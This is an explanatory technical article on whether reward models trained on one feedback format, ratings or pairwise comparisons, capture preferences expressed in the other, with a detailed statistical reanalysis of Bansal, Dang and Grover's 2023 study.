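# Do reward models capture preferences expressed in a different feedback format?

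## Feedback formats, reward models and what faithful transfer would mean

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, representing how good the response is. Developers use reward models in the later training of language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT. They collect judgements of responses from people or from another language model, fit the reward model to those judgements, and then adjust the language model so that its responses receive higher rewards. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the language model being adjusted is called the policy. In *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF, Lambert compares the reward model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a game or a robot's surroundings supply the reward. RLHF has no such source, so developers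 have to learn a reward from judgements. They also subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because the learned reward is only a proxy for the quality of a response.

The feedback format is the form in which people give these judgements. One annotator gives a response 5 out of 7, another picks the better of two responses, and the user of a product clicks a thumbs-up. Developers usually read the resulting reward as a measure of what people prefer, whatever the format, and they often reuse reward models that somebody else trained. Lambert notes in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that many teams new to the method skip collecting human data and use AI feedback or an off-the-shelf reward model instead. That practice is sound only if a model trained on one format also predicts the judgements people give in another.

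### Ratings and comparisons

A rating is a score given to one response on a fixed scale. A comparison is a choice of the better of two responses to the same prompt, sometimes with ties allowed. These are the two dominant formats, though there are others, such as demonstrations, in which the annotator writes a good response. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that almost everyone trains on comparisons, reduced to one chosen and one rejected response, and keeps ratings as supplementary data.

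A rating and a comparison can differ in both answer scale and presentation. The scale is either a score for each response or a verdict on the pair, and the annotator sees the responses either one at a time (separate presentation) or side by side (joint presentation). Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, changed both. Their annotators scored each response by itself from 1 to 7, and in a different task saw two responses together and answered "response 1", "response 2" or "equal". Any disagreement between the two sets of answers could therefore come from the scale, the presentation, or both. Presentation can matter because an annotator who sees only one response has to supply a standard to judge it by, while a second response can reveal an omission the annotator would otherwise have missed.

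An annotator can see two responses side by side and still score each of them from 1 to 7, and comparisons can also use a graded scale. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether chatbot users want answers that draw on stored facts about them, participants saw two responses together and chose among five options from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Early work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used an eight-point scale. Lambert points out that an even number of points rules out ties, and that the developers still reduced the eight points to a binary choice before training. A "five-point scale" in a dataset's description may therefore belong to either format, so the reader has to check whether annotators used it to score each response or to compare two.

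### Two losses

Training a model means adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures the model's errors on the data. The two feedback formats require different losses.

For comparisons the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry loss, after a statistical model of 1952. Write *r(x, y)* for the reward that the model gives to response *y* on prompt *x*. Let *a* be the response the annotator chose and *b* the one rejected. The Bradley-Terry model sets the probability of that choice to

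P(*a* chosen over *b*) = σ( *r(x, a)* − *r(x, b)* ), with σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 0.5. A reward gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The loss on one comparison is the negative logarithm of this probability:

loss = −log σ( *r(x, a)* − *r(x, b)* ).

The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below. Training raises the rewards of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, most strongly when the model scores the rejected response much higher.

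*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that yields this formula. Each response has a fixed true value. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's value and chooses the response with the higher total. The difference between an annotator's two biases follows a logistic distribution centred on zero, so the biases balance out across annotators. The feedback format can violate this last assumption. If joint presentation makes most annotators favour, say, the longer response, that bias does not balance out, and the fitted reward includes it as if it were part of the response's value. The common practice of mixing formats rests on a stronger assumption, that all of them express the same reward. Lambert lists the dependence of preferences on context and framing among the reasons to doubt this.

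For ratings the usual choice is a regression loss. Let *h* be the score the annotator gave to response *y*. Then

loss = ( *r(x, y)* − *h* )².

If the given rating is 7, a prediction of 5 gives a loss of 4, and a prediction of 6 gives a loss of 1. Bansal and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and passed the model's output through the sigmoid before taking the difference, which keeps predictions on the same scale. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, this loss is computed from a single response and a single score.

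### What comparisons leave open

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two rewards on the same prompt, so adding any constant to all rewards on that prompt does not change the loss. Statisticians say that the model's values are not identifiable, and the survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) states this for the general case. In reward modelling, the constant can differ between prompts because annotators normally compare only responses to the same prompt.

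The table gives an example that compares annotators' ratings with the rewards from two models, for two prompts with two responses each. Annotators rated the responses to the first prompt 7 and 6, and those to the second 3 and 2. Model A's rewards match these ratings exactly. Model B's rewards are 6 lower than Model A's on the first prompt and 2 higher on the second.

| | Rating | Model A | Model B |
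|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, better response | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Prompt 1, worse response | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Prompt 2, better response | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Prompt 2, worse response | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Bradley-Terry loss per pair | | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Regression loss, mean | | 0 | 20 |
| Correlation with ratings, all four responses | | 1.00 | −0.88 |

Both models have a reward gap of 1 on each prompt, so both predict that the better response is preferred with probability 0.73, and we could not distinguish them by collecting more comparisons within these prompts. Model B, however, gives higher rewards to the poor answers to the second prompt than to the excellent answers to the first. An evaluator who correlated Model B's rewards with the ratings would get −0.88 and might conclude that people's preferences in comparisons are the opposite of those in ratings. But the model orders every same-prompt pair as the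 ratings do.

Reward gaps between responses to the same prompt need not match rating gaps either. In the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 1 means that annotators choose the higher-reward response 73% of the time, while a rating gap of 1 is one step on an annotator's seven-point scale. There is no fixed conversion between these units. If annotators always chose the higher-rated response, the Bradley-Terry loss would keep falling however large the reward gap became.

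Whether the missing constant matters depends on how the reward model is used. It is irrelevant when choosing among responses to one prompt, and Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used this way only needs to rank them correctly. It also makes no difference to reinforcement learning with the usual penalty, because a term that depends only on the prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged, as Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Pointwise or Pairwise*. The constant matters when developers select across prompts. Lambert describes two ways to filter responses for further training. Developers can keep the best response to each prompt, or they can pool all the responses and keep those with the highest rewards. If they pool them, Model B would fill the training set with the answers that annotators rated 3 and 2.

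Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured the effect of leaving each prompt's mean rating out of reward model training. They trained two versions of a small language model as a reward model on HelpSteer, a public dataset in which annotators scored responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The loss for one version included the difference between the mean reward and the mean rating on each prompt. The other version's loss omitted this term and used only differences within a prompt. The version without the term ordered slightly more held-out same-prompt pairs correctly (76.1% against 75.3%). But when each version selected its top 30% of responses from all prompts together, the responses selected by the version without the term had a mean rating 0.118 points lower.

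The pairwise loss does not determine a reward model's level on each prompt, but the level a trained model learns can still be of some use. For three released reward models trained on comparisons, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated the level on each prompt from separately generated responses and subtracted it. The mean helpfulness of the selected responses fell for all three, by 0.15 to 0.33 points. A different training run might produce different levels, however.

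A fair test of transfer therefore depends on its direction. An evaluator can fairly expect a comparison-trained model to reproduce the order of the ratings within each prompt, but not their level across prompts, because its training data did not contain that information. An evaluator can test a rating-trained model directly against comparisons, because the model gives every response a score and the difference between two scores implies a choice.

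### Three levels of test

Researchers have tested transfer at three levels, and results from one level often circulate as though they settled another.

The simplest test is whether the labels agree, which requires no reward model. Annotators judge the same responses in both formats, and the researcher converts the ratings into an order (a 5 against a 4 counts as a win for the 5) and counts how often it matches the comparison. If two responses are both rated 5 but the comparison favours one, the mismatch is mild and may only mean that the rating scale is coarse. If the two formats pick different winners, which is called a flip, they contradict each other. A single percentage of "disagreement" can hide which kind of mismatch is more common. Label agreement shows whether the formats differ, but not whether a reward model learns that difference. Random mismatches across thousands of pairs tend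 to average out in training, while a small but consistent bias, for instance towards longer responses, survives.

Predicting held-out labels tests the reward model itself. The researcher trains the model on one format and checks it against judgements in the other, on prompts not used in training. This is cross-format transfer in the strict sense. The score means little without a control, which is a model of the same size trained on as much data in the test format. If a rating-trained model predicts 65% of held-out comparisons and a comparison-trained control predicts 66%, almost nothing was lost between the formats. If the control predicts 75%, a good deal was lost. When the model learned from comparisons and the held-out labels are ratings, the score has to be accuracy on pairs of responses to the same prompt, for the reason that Model B illustrates.

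Accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't settle what happens when a policy is optimised against the reward, because optimisation pushes the policy towards responses with unusually high rewards, which are rare among ordinary pairs. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of reward-model accuracy, found that its scores strongly predicted results when developers used the reward model only to pick among finished responses. In full RLHF training, results also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model family. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write a rationale before their verdict, and found that label accuracy only weakly predicted the quality of the trained policies. A score that also required the rationale to be right predicted it much better. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". High cross-format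 accuracy is therefore encouraging but not sufficient, and the remaining test is to train policies with both kinds of reward model and have people judge the output in both formats.

### The noise ceiling

People do not fully agree with themselves, so no test at any level should expect 100%. The noise ceiling is the best agreement attainable given how often annotators change their judgements when they repeat them in the same format. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a test in which ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They favoured the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). The figure was 73.9% where the original answer had been "much better" and 58.6%, not far from chance, where it had been "slightly better". With 75 cases, the overall figure is uncertain by about eleven points either way, so it is only a rough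 estimate.

If repeating a comparison gives the same answer 68% of the time, then ratings that express the same preferences with as much noise would also match the comparisons on only about 68% of pairs. A 32% disagreement rate between formats would then be no evidence of a format effect, and only disagreement above that rate would need explaining.

The ceiling for a model is usually higher than the repeat rate, because a model need not be noisy. If we ignore ties and assume that a participant picks their usual favourite with probability *p* on every pair, two sessions agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², the chance that both choices are the favourite or both are the other response. A repeat rate of 68% then gives *p* = 0.8, so a model that always predicted the favourite would match 80% of single judgements. At the other extreme, participants might be perfectly consistent on 36% of the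 pairs and choose at random on the rest. The repeat rate would still be 68%, but the best possible model would also score 68%. The true ceiling lies between 68% and 80%, and repeat data of this kind cannot narrow that range.

Accuracy figures should therefore be compared with how often repeated annotation gives the same label. The reward model in the memory study predicted 72.8% of choices on the clear "much better" pairs, close to the 73.9% rate at which participants repeated such choices. In *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for reward models of music, fresh annotations matched the original labels about 75% of the time, and the benchmark's own reward model scored 74% on how well the music fitted the instructions and 78% on musicality. The 78% score exceeds the re-annotation rate but is not a sign of cheating or overfitting, because the same arithmetic puts a model's maximum accuracy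 somewhere between 75% and about 85%.

Ratings need a different calculation, because the usual measure is a correlation with the average score of several raters. *SCRIBE* (2026), a paper on representations of meaning, uses the result that a model with perfectly correct values correlates with the average of *n* raters at the square root of that average's reliability. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the items and not from the raters. In the most consistent of the three sets of ratings in *SCRIBE*, a single rating had a reliability of 0.40, which caps the correlation at 0.63. Averaging eight raters raises the reliability to 0.84 and the cap to 0.92. A reward model that correlates at 0.6 with such ratings could thus be nearly perfect if one person scored each response, or clearly deficient if eight did. If the model learned from comparisons, this correlation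 should again be computed within prompts.

### Best-of-n and the format interaction

The simplest way to turn a reward model into a policy for testing is best-of-n: sample *n* responses to a prompt from an unchanged language model, score them with the reward model and return the highest-scoring one. Bansal and colleagues used *n* = 64. The method requires no further training, so two policies built from the same samples differ only in the reward model used. It is also a demanding test of agreement, because two reward models can rank most random pairs the same way and still select different responses out of 64. The top candidates are close together, so each model's particular errors determine which one it selects. Adding a constant to all rewards on a prompt does not change the choice, so a comparison-trained model is at no disadvantage.

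Judging one policy from each kind of reward model in both formats gives a two-by-two table of results. The table below uses invented win rates against a fixed reference system.

| | Judged by comparisons | Judged by ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Policy from comparison-trained reward model | 50% | 55% |
| Policy from rating-trained reward model | 44% | 53% |

The format interaction is the sum of the two same-format advantages. Judged by comparisons, the comparison-trained policy leads by 50 − 44 = 6 points. Judged by ratings, the rating-trained policy trails by 2 points (53 − 55 = −2), so the sum is 4. This sum measures the extra success that policies have when people judge them in the format their reward model learned from. If one policy were better by a fixed amount in both formats, that amount would be added to one advantage and subtracted from the other. If raters were equally more generous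 to both policies in one format, the generosity would cancel when one policy's score is subtracted from the other's.

A positive interaction is weaker evidence when only one of the two advantages is positive, as here. Ratings on a short scale produce many ties, which can shrink every gap between policies. A true lead of 6 points that ratings compressed to 2 would produce this table even if neither format favoured its own policy. Compression can't explain a result in which each policy wins in its own format, because it does not reverse a lead. The interaction also carries sampling error from the four figures it combines. With 500 prompts and win rates near one half, each figure has a standard error of about 2.2 points and the interaction has one of about 4.5, or somewhat less if the same prompts appear in all four cells. An interaction of 4 points would then be indistinguishable from zero.

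Even a large and certain interaction would show only that the choice of training format affects the policy's behaviour and that people notice. If the two columns ranked the policies in opposite orders, we could not tell from the table which ranking to trust.

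## Ratings and comparisons collected separately: the 2023 study by Bansal, Dang and Grover

In 2023 Bansal and colleagues reported that preferences inferred from ratings disagree with those stated in comparisons 60% of the time, for both people and a language model. They also reported that a policy does better when its judges use the same feedback format its reward model was trained on. At face value, these results would mean that a reward model captures little beyond the preferences expressed in one format, but most of the disagreements involve ties, and ordinary annotator noise could explain much of the rest. The policy result is harder to dismiss, but there is little evidence for it in people.

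All the models in the study have long been superseded. The responses came from Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's first LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers. The AI labels came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the reference system in the policy test was OpenAI's DaVinci-003. The exact percentages therefore can't be assumed to hold for current models. No direct replication with current models seems to have appeared, though several later studies are relevant to parts of the result.

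### Collecting the labels

Bansal and colleagues assembled about 5,200 instructions. About 4,000 came from Dolly, a public set of human-written prompts, 252 were user-style requests written by experts, and 1,000 came from a collection of language-processing tasks. The language model Alpaca generated five responses to each instruction, with a limit of 128 tokens (word fragments) per response, so some longer responses stop mid-sentence.

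GPT-3.5 scored 24,600 of these responses one at a time, from 1 to 7, and compared 46,500 pairs. It judged each pair twice, with the order of the responses swapped the second time. If its choice changed with the order, the researchers recorded a tie. They trained the reward models on these labels.

The researchers randomly chose 500 of the same pairs, containing 1,000 responses, for people to judge. They hired 26 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and assigned 13 to each format. Four workers judged each item, for a total of 4,000 ratings and 2,000 comparisons. Workers and GPT-3.5 received the same guidelines, which told them to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as well as their own judgement. The human labels were too few to train on, so the researchers used them only to study agreement.

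Bansal, Dang and Grover combined the responses of three of the four workers to get one human label per item. They averaged the three ratings and rounded to the nearest whole number, a rule they described for a related check of agreement between annotators. For comparisons they took the majority vote, and picked a label at random when the three workers all disagreed. They then converted each pair of ratings into a verdict and counted how often it matched the comparison.

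### What the 60% consists of

The verdicts matched on 40.6% of the human pairs and 42.0% of the GPT-3.5 pairs, so they disagreed on 59.4% and 58.0% respectively. The two disagreement figures are swapped in the paper's introduction. The sums, share of flips and chance rates below are calculated from the published tables, which break the verdicts down by cell.

| | People, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5, 42,000 pairs |
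|---|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie in ratings, winner in comparisons | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Winner in ratings, tie in comparisons | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Different winners (flip) | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| Flips among pairs with a winner in both | 34% | 38% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 33.0% | 38.3% |

In about three-quarters of the human disagreements, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. This happened on 45.0% of all pairs. For GPT-3.5 it happened on 49.1% of pairs, or 85% of the disagreements. Outright contradictions were much rarer. People's ratings and comparisons both produced a winner on 41.5% of pairs. The winners differed on 14.2% of all pairs, which is 34% of the pairs where both formats produced one. For GPT-3.5, both formats produced a winner on 23.2% of pairs and the winners differed on 8.9%, which gives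 a share of 38%. The 34% for humans is based on only about 207 pairs and is uncertain by some 6 or 7 points either way.

Given the low flip count, "60% disagreement" is misleading if it suggests that people reverse their preferences on most pairs. The two formats still aren't close, though. The chance row shows how often they would match if they were unrelated and each kept its own mix of ties and winners. For people, ratings tie on 40.8% of pairs and comparisons on 30.9%, so unrelated labels would both tie on 0.408 × 0.309 = 12.6% of pairs. They would both favor response 1 on 9.3% and response 2 on 11.1%, for a total of 33.0%. The observed agreement is 40.6%, less than 8 points higher. For GPT-3.5, the margin over chance is under 4 points.

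Ties in the two formats coincide about as often as they would by chance. Human ratings and comparisons both gave ties on 13.3% of pairs, against 12.6% expected by chance. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 27.7% and 27.0%. If ties marked pairs that are equally good, a tie in one format should make a tie in the other more likely, and here it hardly does. Most of the agreement beyond chance comes from pairs where both formats produced a winner.

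One reason is that most ratings fell within a narrow part of the scale. About 80% were above 4, and GPT-3.5 gave mostly 5s and 6s, so two responses often received the same rating even when they differed. People gave many 7s, but rounding their average ratings would make the scale coarser still. Averages of 4.67 and 5.33 both become 5, while 5.33 and 5.67 become 5 and 6, a one-point win. Ties in the comparisons arose differently. People could choose "Equally Good/Bad" but were instructed in the interface to use that option sparingly. GPT-3.5 had no tie option, and its ties are pairs where its answer depended on the order of the responses.

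A tie in ratings can therefore hide a preference, and newer judges still produce such ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of chatbot responses, both by scoring each response separately from 0 to 100 and by comparing the two. The separate scores tied on 59.8% of pairs and the comparisons on 3.9%. On 3,662 pairs, GPT-5's scores tied but the dataset's reference scores favoured one response. The comparison picked that response in 78.5% of these pairs. This share was 66.3% where the gap between the reference scores was small and 94.1% where it was large. Ties were common even on a 101-point scale because GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct values.

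A forced comparison can also produce an arbitrary winner. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored pairs of responses almost equally on a ten-point scale, with mean gaps of 0.19 and 0.36, but still picked winners when asked to compare them. Many of those verdicts changed when the models repeated the comparison. The 27.5% of pairs judged by humans that tied in ratings but had a winner in comparisons probably include both arbitrary choices and preferences that the ratings were too coarse to register, and the published tables can't separate the two. Either way, these mismatches mislead a reward model much less than flips do. A tie drops out of pairwise training, and in regression it pulls the two rewards together, but neither effect pushes the model towards the wrong response.

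### How much of the disagreement is noise

Bansal and colleagues did not ask anyone to repeat a judgement in the same format, so the study has no direct noise ceiling. Agreement between workers can serve as a substitute. The researchers checked the fourth worker's comparison against the combined verdict of the other three, giving half credit when only one of the two was a tie, and found 62.7% agreement.

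The same scoring rule, which counts a one-sided tie as half a match, can be applied across formats. The human table has 40.6% exact matches and 45.0% one-sided ties, which gives a score of 63.1% (40.6 + 22.5). Ratings agreed with comparisons about as well as one worker's comparison agreed with those of three others. Unrelated labels would score about 56% under this rule, so neither figure is far above chance.

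The two numbers are not exactly comparable. The cross-format figure compares one label combined from three workers with another combined from three workers, while the within-format figure compares one worker's label with a label combined from three. A combined label varies less than one person's, so if both formats expressed identical preferences, we would expect the cross-format figure to be somewhat higher than 62.7%. It is nearly the same, so the formats may really differ, though by far less than the 60% headline figure suggests.

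Annotator noise could also produce the 34% flip rate without any format effect. Suppose that each pair has one underlying favourite, the same in both formats, and that each combined label matches it independently with probability *p*. Agreement on 66% of pairs then implies *p* = 0.78, which a majority of three workers would reach if each picked the favourite 70% of the time. Annotators may well be this inconsistent, since the chatbot users in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* favoured the same response only 68.0% of the time when they repeated a comparison. The calculation ignores ties and assumes every pair is equally hard.

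The ratings were noisy too. A fourth worker's rating differed from the combined rating of three others by 1.08 points on average, nearly as much as the rating gaps that decided the winners. The mean gap between the two responses was 1.58 points when ratings and comparisons produced the same winner and 1.28 when they produced different winners. For GPT-3.5, the gaps were 1.22 and 1.12. The four workers who compared a pair also disagreed with each other more when the formats produced different winners. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the inconsistent pairs are closer in quality, which seems right. Random error also changes the winner most easily when a pair is close.

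Later language-model judges also give varying scores when they rate the same response repeatedly. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten scores per response from each of twelve judge models, and even the most stable reached only 70–80% agreement. Those judges ran at a setting that adds randomness to their output, whereas GPT-3.5 ran at temperature 0, which removes most of it. GPT-3.5 was instead unstable in its comparisons, changing its answer on 47.1% of pairs when the order of the two responses changed.

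Bansal and colleagues tested the result's robustness in several ways. The human disagreement rate had a standard deviation of 1.6 points across four random selections of three workers, and GPT-3.5's rate had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across temperatures. A later version of GPT-3.5 disagreed with itself across formats on 54% of pairs and GPT-4 on 50%, each with an uncertainty of about 4 points. These checks show that the 60% did not depend on one selection or one model, but they don't rule out noise, because equally noisy annotators would give a similarly stable rate. GPT-4's lower rate could reflect either steadier judgements or a weaker format effect.

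Bansal, Dang and Grover use workers' explanations to argue that ratings and comparisons differ systematically. For 50 instructions, they asked new workers to explain their answers, with three workers per item and, again, different people in each format. One instruction asked for an account of the video game series *Age of Empires* based on a long passage. The first response summarised the passage, and the second copied most of it until it hit the length limit. Separate raters gave the summary 5 and the copy 4, and two of the three who rated the copy complained that it merely reproduced the input. All three workers who saw the responses together chose the copy because it had more detail. The two groups plausibly applied different standards because of how they saw the responses. Those comparing them may have found the summary incomplete next to a fuller text, while the raters, who saw each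 response alone, judged it against the instruction and the passage.

In another example, a complicated instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people. Neither response complied. Separate raters listed the violations and scored the longer response 2 and the shorter one 4. Two of the three workers who compared the responses preferred the longer one, and one of them called the shorter one "kind of boring in comparison". In both this example and the previous one, workers preferred the denser response in comparisons even though it had the lower rating. The paper's abstract describes the opposite case, in which people rated denser responses higher but preferred accuracy in comparisons.

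The examples make a format effect plausible, but they don't show how common it is. The researchers chose them for illustration, and workers disagreed even within one format. For instance, the three ratings of the copied *Age of Empires* text were 2, 6 and 4. The study checked quantitatively for only one specific bias, a preference for longer responses, and did not find it. Chosen and rejected responses in the human comparisons both averaged 49.5 words, and human ratings did not rise with length. A general preference for longer text in one format therefore does not explain the effect, at least among responses this short.

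Later human evidence from outside chatbots suggests that ratings and comparisons agree more closely. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.85 between experts' direct scores of texts and scores derived from human comparisons on one dataset. If both sets of scores are roughly bell-shaped, this works out to the two formats disagreeing on the order of about 17% of randomly drawn pairs, half the rate among the Alpaca pairs. Texts drawn from a whole dataset usually differ more than two answers by the same model to the same prompt, and each derived score combines many comparisons, so we would expect a lower rate even if all the disagreement were noise.

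### Different people and different prompts

Noise isn't the only rival explanation. The two formats also differed in who answered and in what the researchers asked.

Because 13 workers gave ratings and 13 others made comparisons, a difference between the formats could come from differences between two small groups of people. Ratings have another problem. Each response was rated separately, so different workers may have rated the two responses in a pair. A one-point gap may then mean only that the lower-rated response had stricter raters. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), in which experts judged the aesthetic quality of images in both formats, shows how much raters can differ. Individual experts' mean ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a scale from 1 to 5, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. In comparisons, a strict judge applies the same strictness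 to both images, and the experts' individual orderings were closer to the group's consensus. In the Alpaca data, averaging ratings over three workers reduces the effect of differences between raters but doesn't remove it.

The GPT-3.5 labels avoid this problem because one model gave both kinds, and their flip rate was if anything slightly higher. But the rating prompt told the model to think step by step before giving a number, while the comparison prompt told it to print one of two choices "with no other text", which prevented written reasoning. Models of that generation often judged better when they wrote out their reasoning first, so this difference may explain some of the disagreement.

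*The Comparative Trap* (2024) gives an idea of how much this could matter. On examples designed to mislead, a language-model judge scored 36.05% when it compared responses without reasoning, 40.12% when it compared them with reasoning, and 52.35% when it rated them separately. Reasoning closed only a quarter of the gap, which suggests that the difference in prompts explains part of the GPT-3.5 result but probably not all of it. The share could be different on ordinary responses.

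The researchers also handled unstable answers differently in the two formats. They tested each comparison by swapping the order of the responses, and labelled it a tie if the answer changed, which removed it from training. They did not test the ratings for stability, so a pair rated 6 and 5 counted as a win even if a second request would have returned 5 and 6. For GPT-3.5, 19.4 of the 58 points of disagreement come from pairs that had a winner in the ratings but a comparison that changed with the order. These pairs are weak evidence about whether the model prefers different things in the two formats. Scores and comparisons still conflict in later judges, and *TrustJudge* (2025) proposes ways to reduce these conflicts.

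### Ratings given side by side

In an appendix, Bansal and colleagues report a third format, in which the annotator still rated each response from 1 to 7 but saw two responses together. The researchers converted these side-by-side ratings into verdicts and compared them with the verdicts from the separate ratings.

The two sets disagreed on 58% of 500 pairs. Both used the same scale, so a difference in scale can't be the cause. The disagreement is about as large as the one between separate ratings and comparisons. Bansal and colleagues infer that annotators attend to different qualities when they see two responses together. If they are right, most of the disagreement comes from how the responses are presented, and a developer who wants ratings and comparisons to agree should show the responses in the same way for both. This explanation fits HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset in which ratings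 and comparisons come from the same session and agree much more closely.

Two gaps weaken the inference. Nobody repeated the separate ratings, so we don't know how often a second round would have given different results. The paper also does not state whether people or GPT-3.5 gave the side-by-side ratings. If the side-by-side ratings had ties as often as the separate ones, two unrelated sets of human labels would disagree on 66% of pairs, and the reported 58% would be a modest improvement on chance. GPT-3.5's ratings tied much more often, so two unrelated sets of its labels would disagree on 58% of pairs, the same as the reported figure (arithmetic). The side-by-side ratings may have had fewer ties, in which case the chance rate would be higher for both people and GPT-3.5.

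The paper doesn't report how often the side-by-side ratings agreed with the original comparisons. Both formats show the two responses together, so that figure would have isolated the effect of the rating scale. If the two had agreed on, say, 80% of pairs while separate ratings agreed with either on only 40%, there would be strong evidence that presentation matters. If all three had disagreed with each other at the same rate, noise would be the simplest explanation. The side-by-side result therefore makes an effect of presentation plausible but doesn't show how large it is.

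### The policy test

The second half of the study tests whether any of the disagreement between labels remains after training. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings with the regression loss and another on its comparisons, with ties removed, using the Bradley-Terry loss. Both reward models were copies of Alpaca-7B adapted by training a small number of added weights. They did not report either reward model's accuracy on the other format's held-out labels, which would have tested transfer directly, and instead evaluated policies.

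The best-of-64 policies chose from Alpaca's responses to 553 new instructions from four public test sets. Crowd workers judged each policy's response against DaVinci-003's answer to the same instruction in both formats, with one worker per judgement. In the comparison format, a worker chose between the two responses. In the rating format, workers scored the responses separately, and the higher score won. A tie counted as half a win in both formats.

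When judged by human comparisons, the comparison-trained policy won 45.1% of the time and the rating-trained policy 39.2%, a difference of 5.9 points. When judged by human ratings, the rating-trained policy was about 5 points above Alpaca without any selection, and the comparison-trained policy was about 4 points above it. The paper rounds these figures, and the rating-trained policy's lead before rounding is about 0.7 points. The format interaction is the sum of the two leads, or about 6.6 points.

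The same calculation works for three more experiments, all of which used GPT-3.5 as the judge. The leads and interactions in the table are calculated from the published win rates.

| Experiment | Judge | Comparison-trained lead, judged by comparisons | Rating-trained lead, judged by ratings | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, Alpaca reward models | People | 5.9 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| RoBERTa reward models | GPT-3.5 | 3.4 | 5.7 | 9.1 |
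| Ratings converted to pairs, same loss for both | GPT-3.5 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| Policy fine-tuned on selected responses | GPT-3.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

All eight leads are positive, so every policy won in its own format, but most of the leads are small for a test of this size. With 553 instructions, an interaction has a standard error of about 4.3 points, or somewhat less because of ties and shared instructions. By this rough standard, the RoBERTa result is probably more than chance, the human and conversion results are borderline, and the fine-tuning result could easily be chance. The approximate 95% range for the human result is −2 to 15 points.

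The interaction in the human evaluations also comes almost entirely from one column. The comparison-trained policy leads clearly under comparisons, and the two policies are nearly level under ratings. A similar pattern could appear if the comparison-trained policy were simply better and the many ties on the rating scale hid most of its lead. The gains over unselected Alpaca are some evidence against that explanation. If ratings compressed every gap equally, both policies' gains should have shrunk by the same factor between the two formats. Instead, the comparison-trained policy's gain fell from 11.2 points to about 4, while the rating-trained policy's went from 5.3 to about 5. However, each gain has an error of about 3 points, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

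The interactions calculated from the results on three of the four test sets are 9.4, 11.9 and 3.9 points, all with the same sign. The paper does not name the judge used for these results. The sets contain only 188, 80 and 129 instructions, and the errors are about 7 to 11 points, so the differences between the three interactions are not meaningful.

### What the ablations rule out

Each of the three extra experiments addresses an objection to the main one. The first objection is that the result might depend on the reward model. Bansal and colleagues replaced Alpaca with RoBERTa-Large, an older and much smaller language model of a different design, and found the largest interaction of the four experiments. Each policy clearly led in its own format, a pattern that compression can't produce.

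The interaction might also come from the training loss and have nothing to do with preferences, because in the main test the reward model for ratings was trained by regression and the one for comparisons with a Bradley-Terry loss. To test this, the researchers converted GPT-3.5's ratings into pairs, discarded the ties, and trained a RoBERTa model on them with the same loss they had used for comparisons. Judged by comparisons, the policy from the converted ratings had a win rate of 45%, against 47.3% for the comparison-trained policy. Judged by ratings, its win rate was 46%, against 42.0%.

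The interaction of 6.3 points is lower than the 9.1 with regression, so the loss may account for some of the effect, though the difference of 2.8 points is well within the error. The rest must come from the labels. This is the most informative control in the paper because the model and the loss are held constant and each policy is still ahead in its own format. However, it does not independently confirm the RoBERTa experiment, because both use the same comparison-trained policy, with identical win rates of 47.3% and 42.0%. An accident in that policy's selections or in its judgements would affect both. The conversion also discards the 57.4% of pairs on which the ratings tied, which is why Bansal and colleagues say they used regression in the main test.

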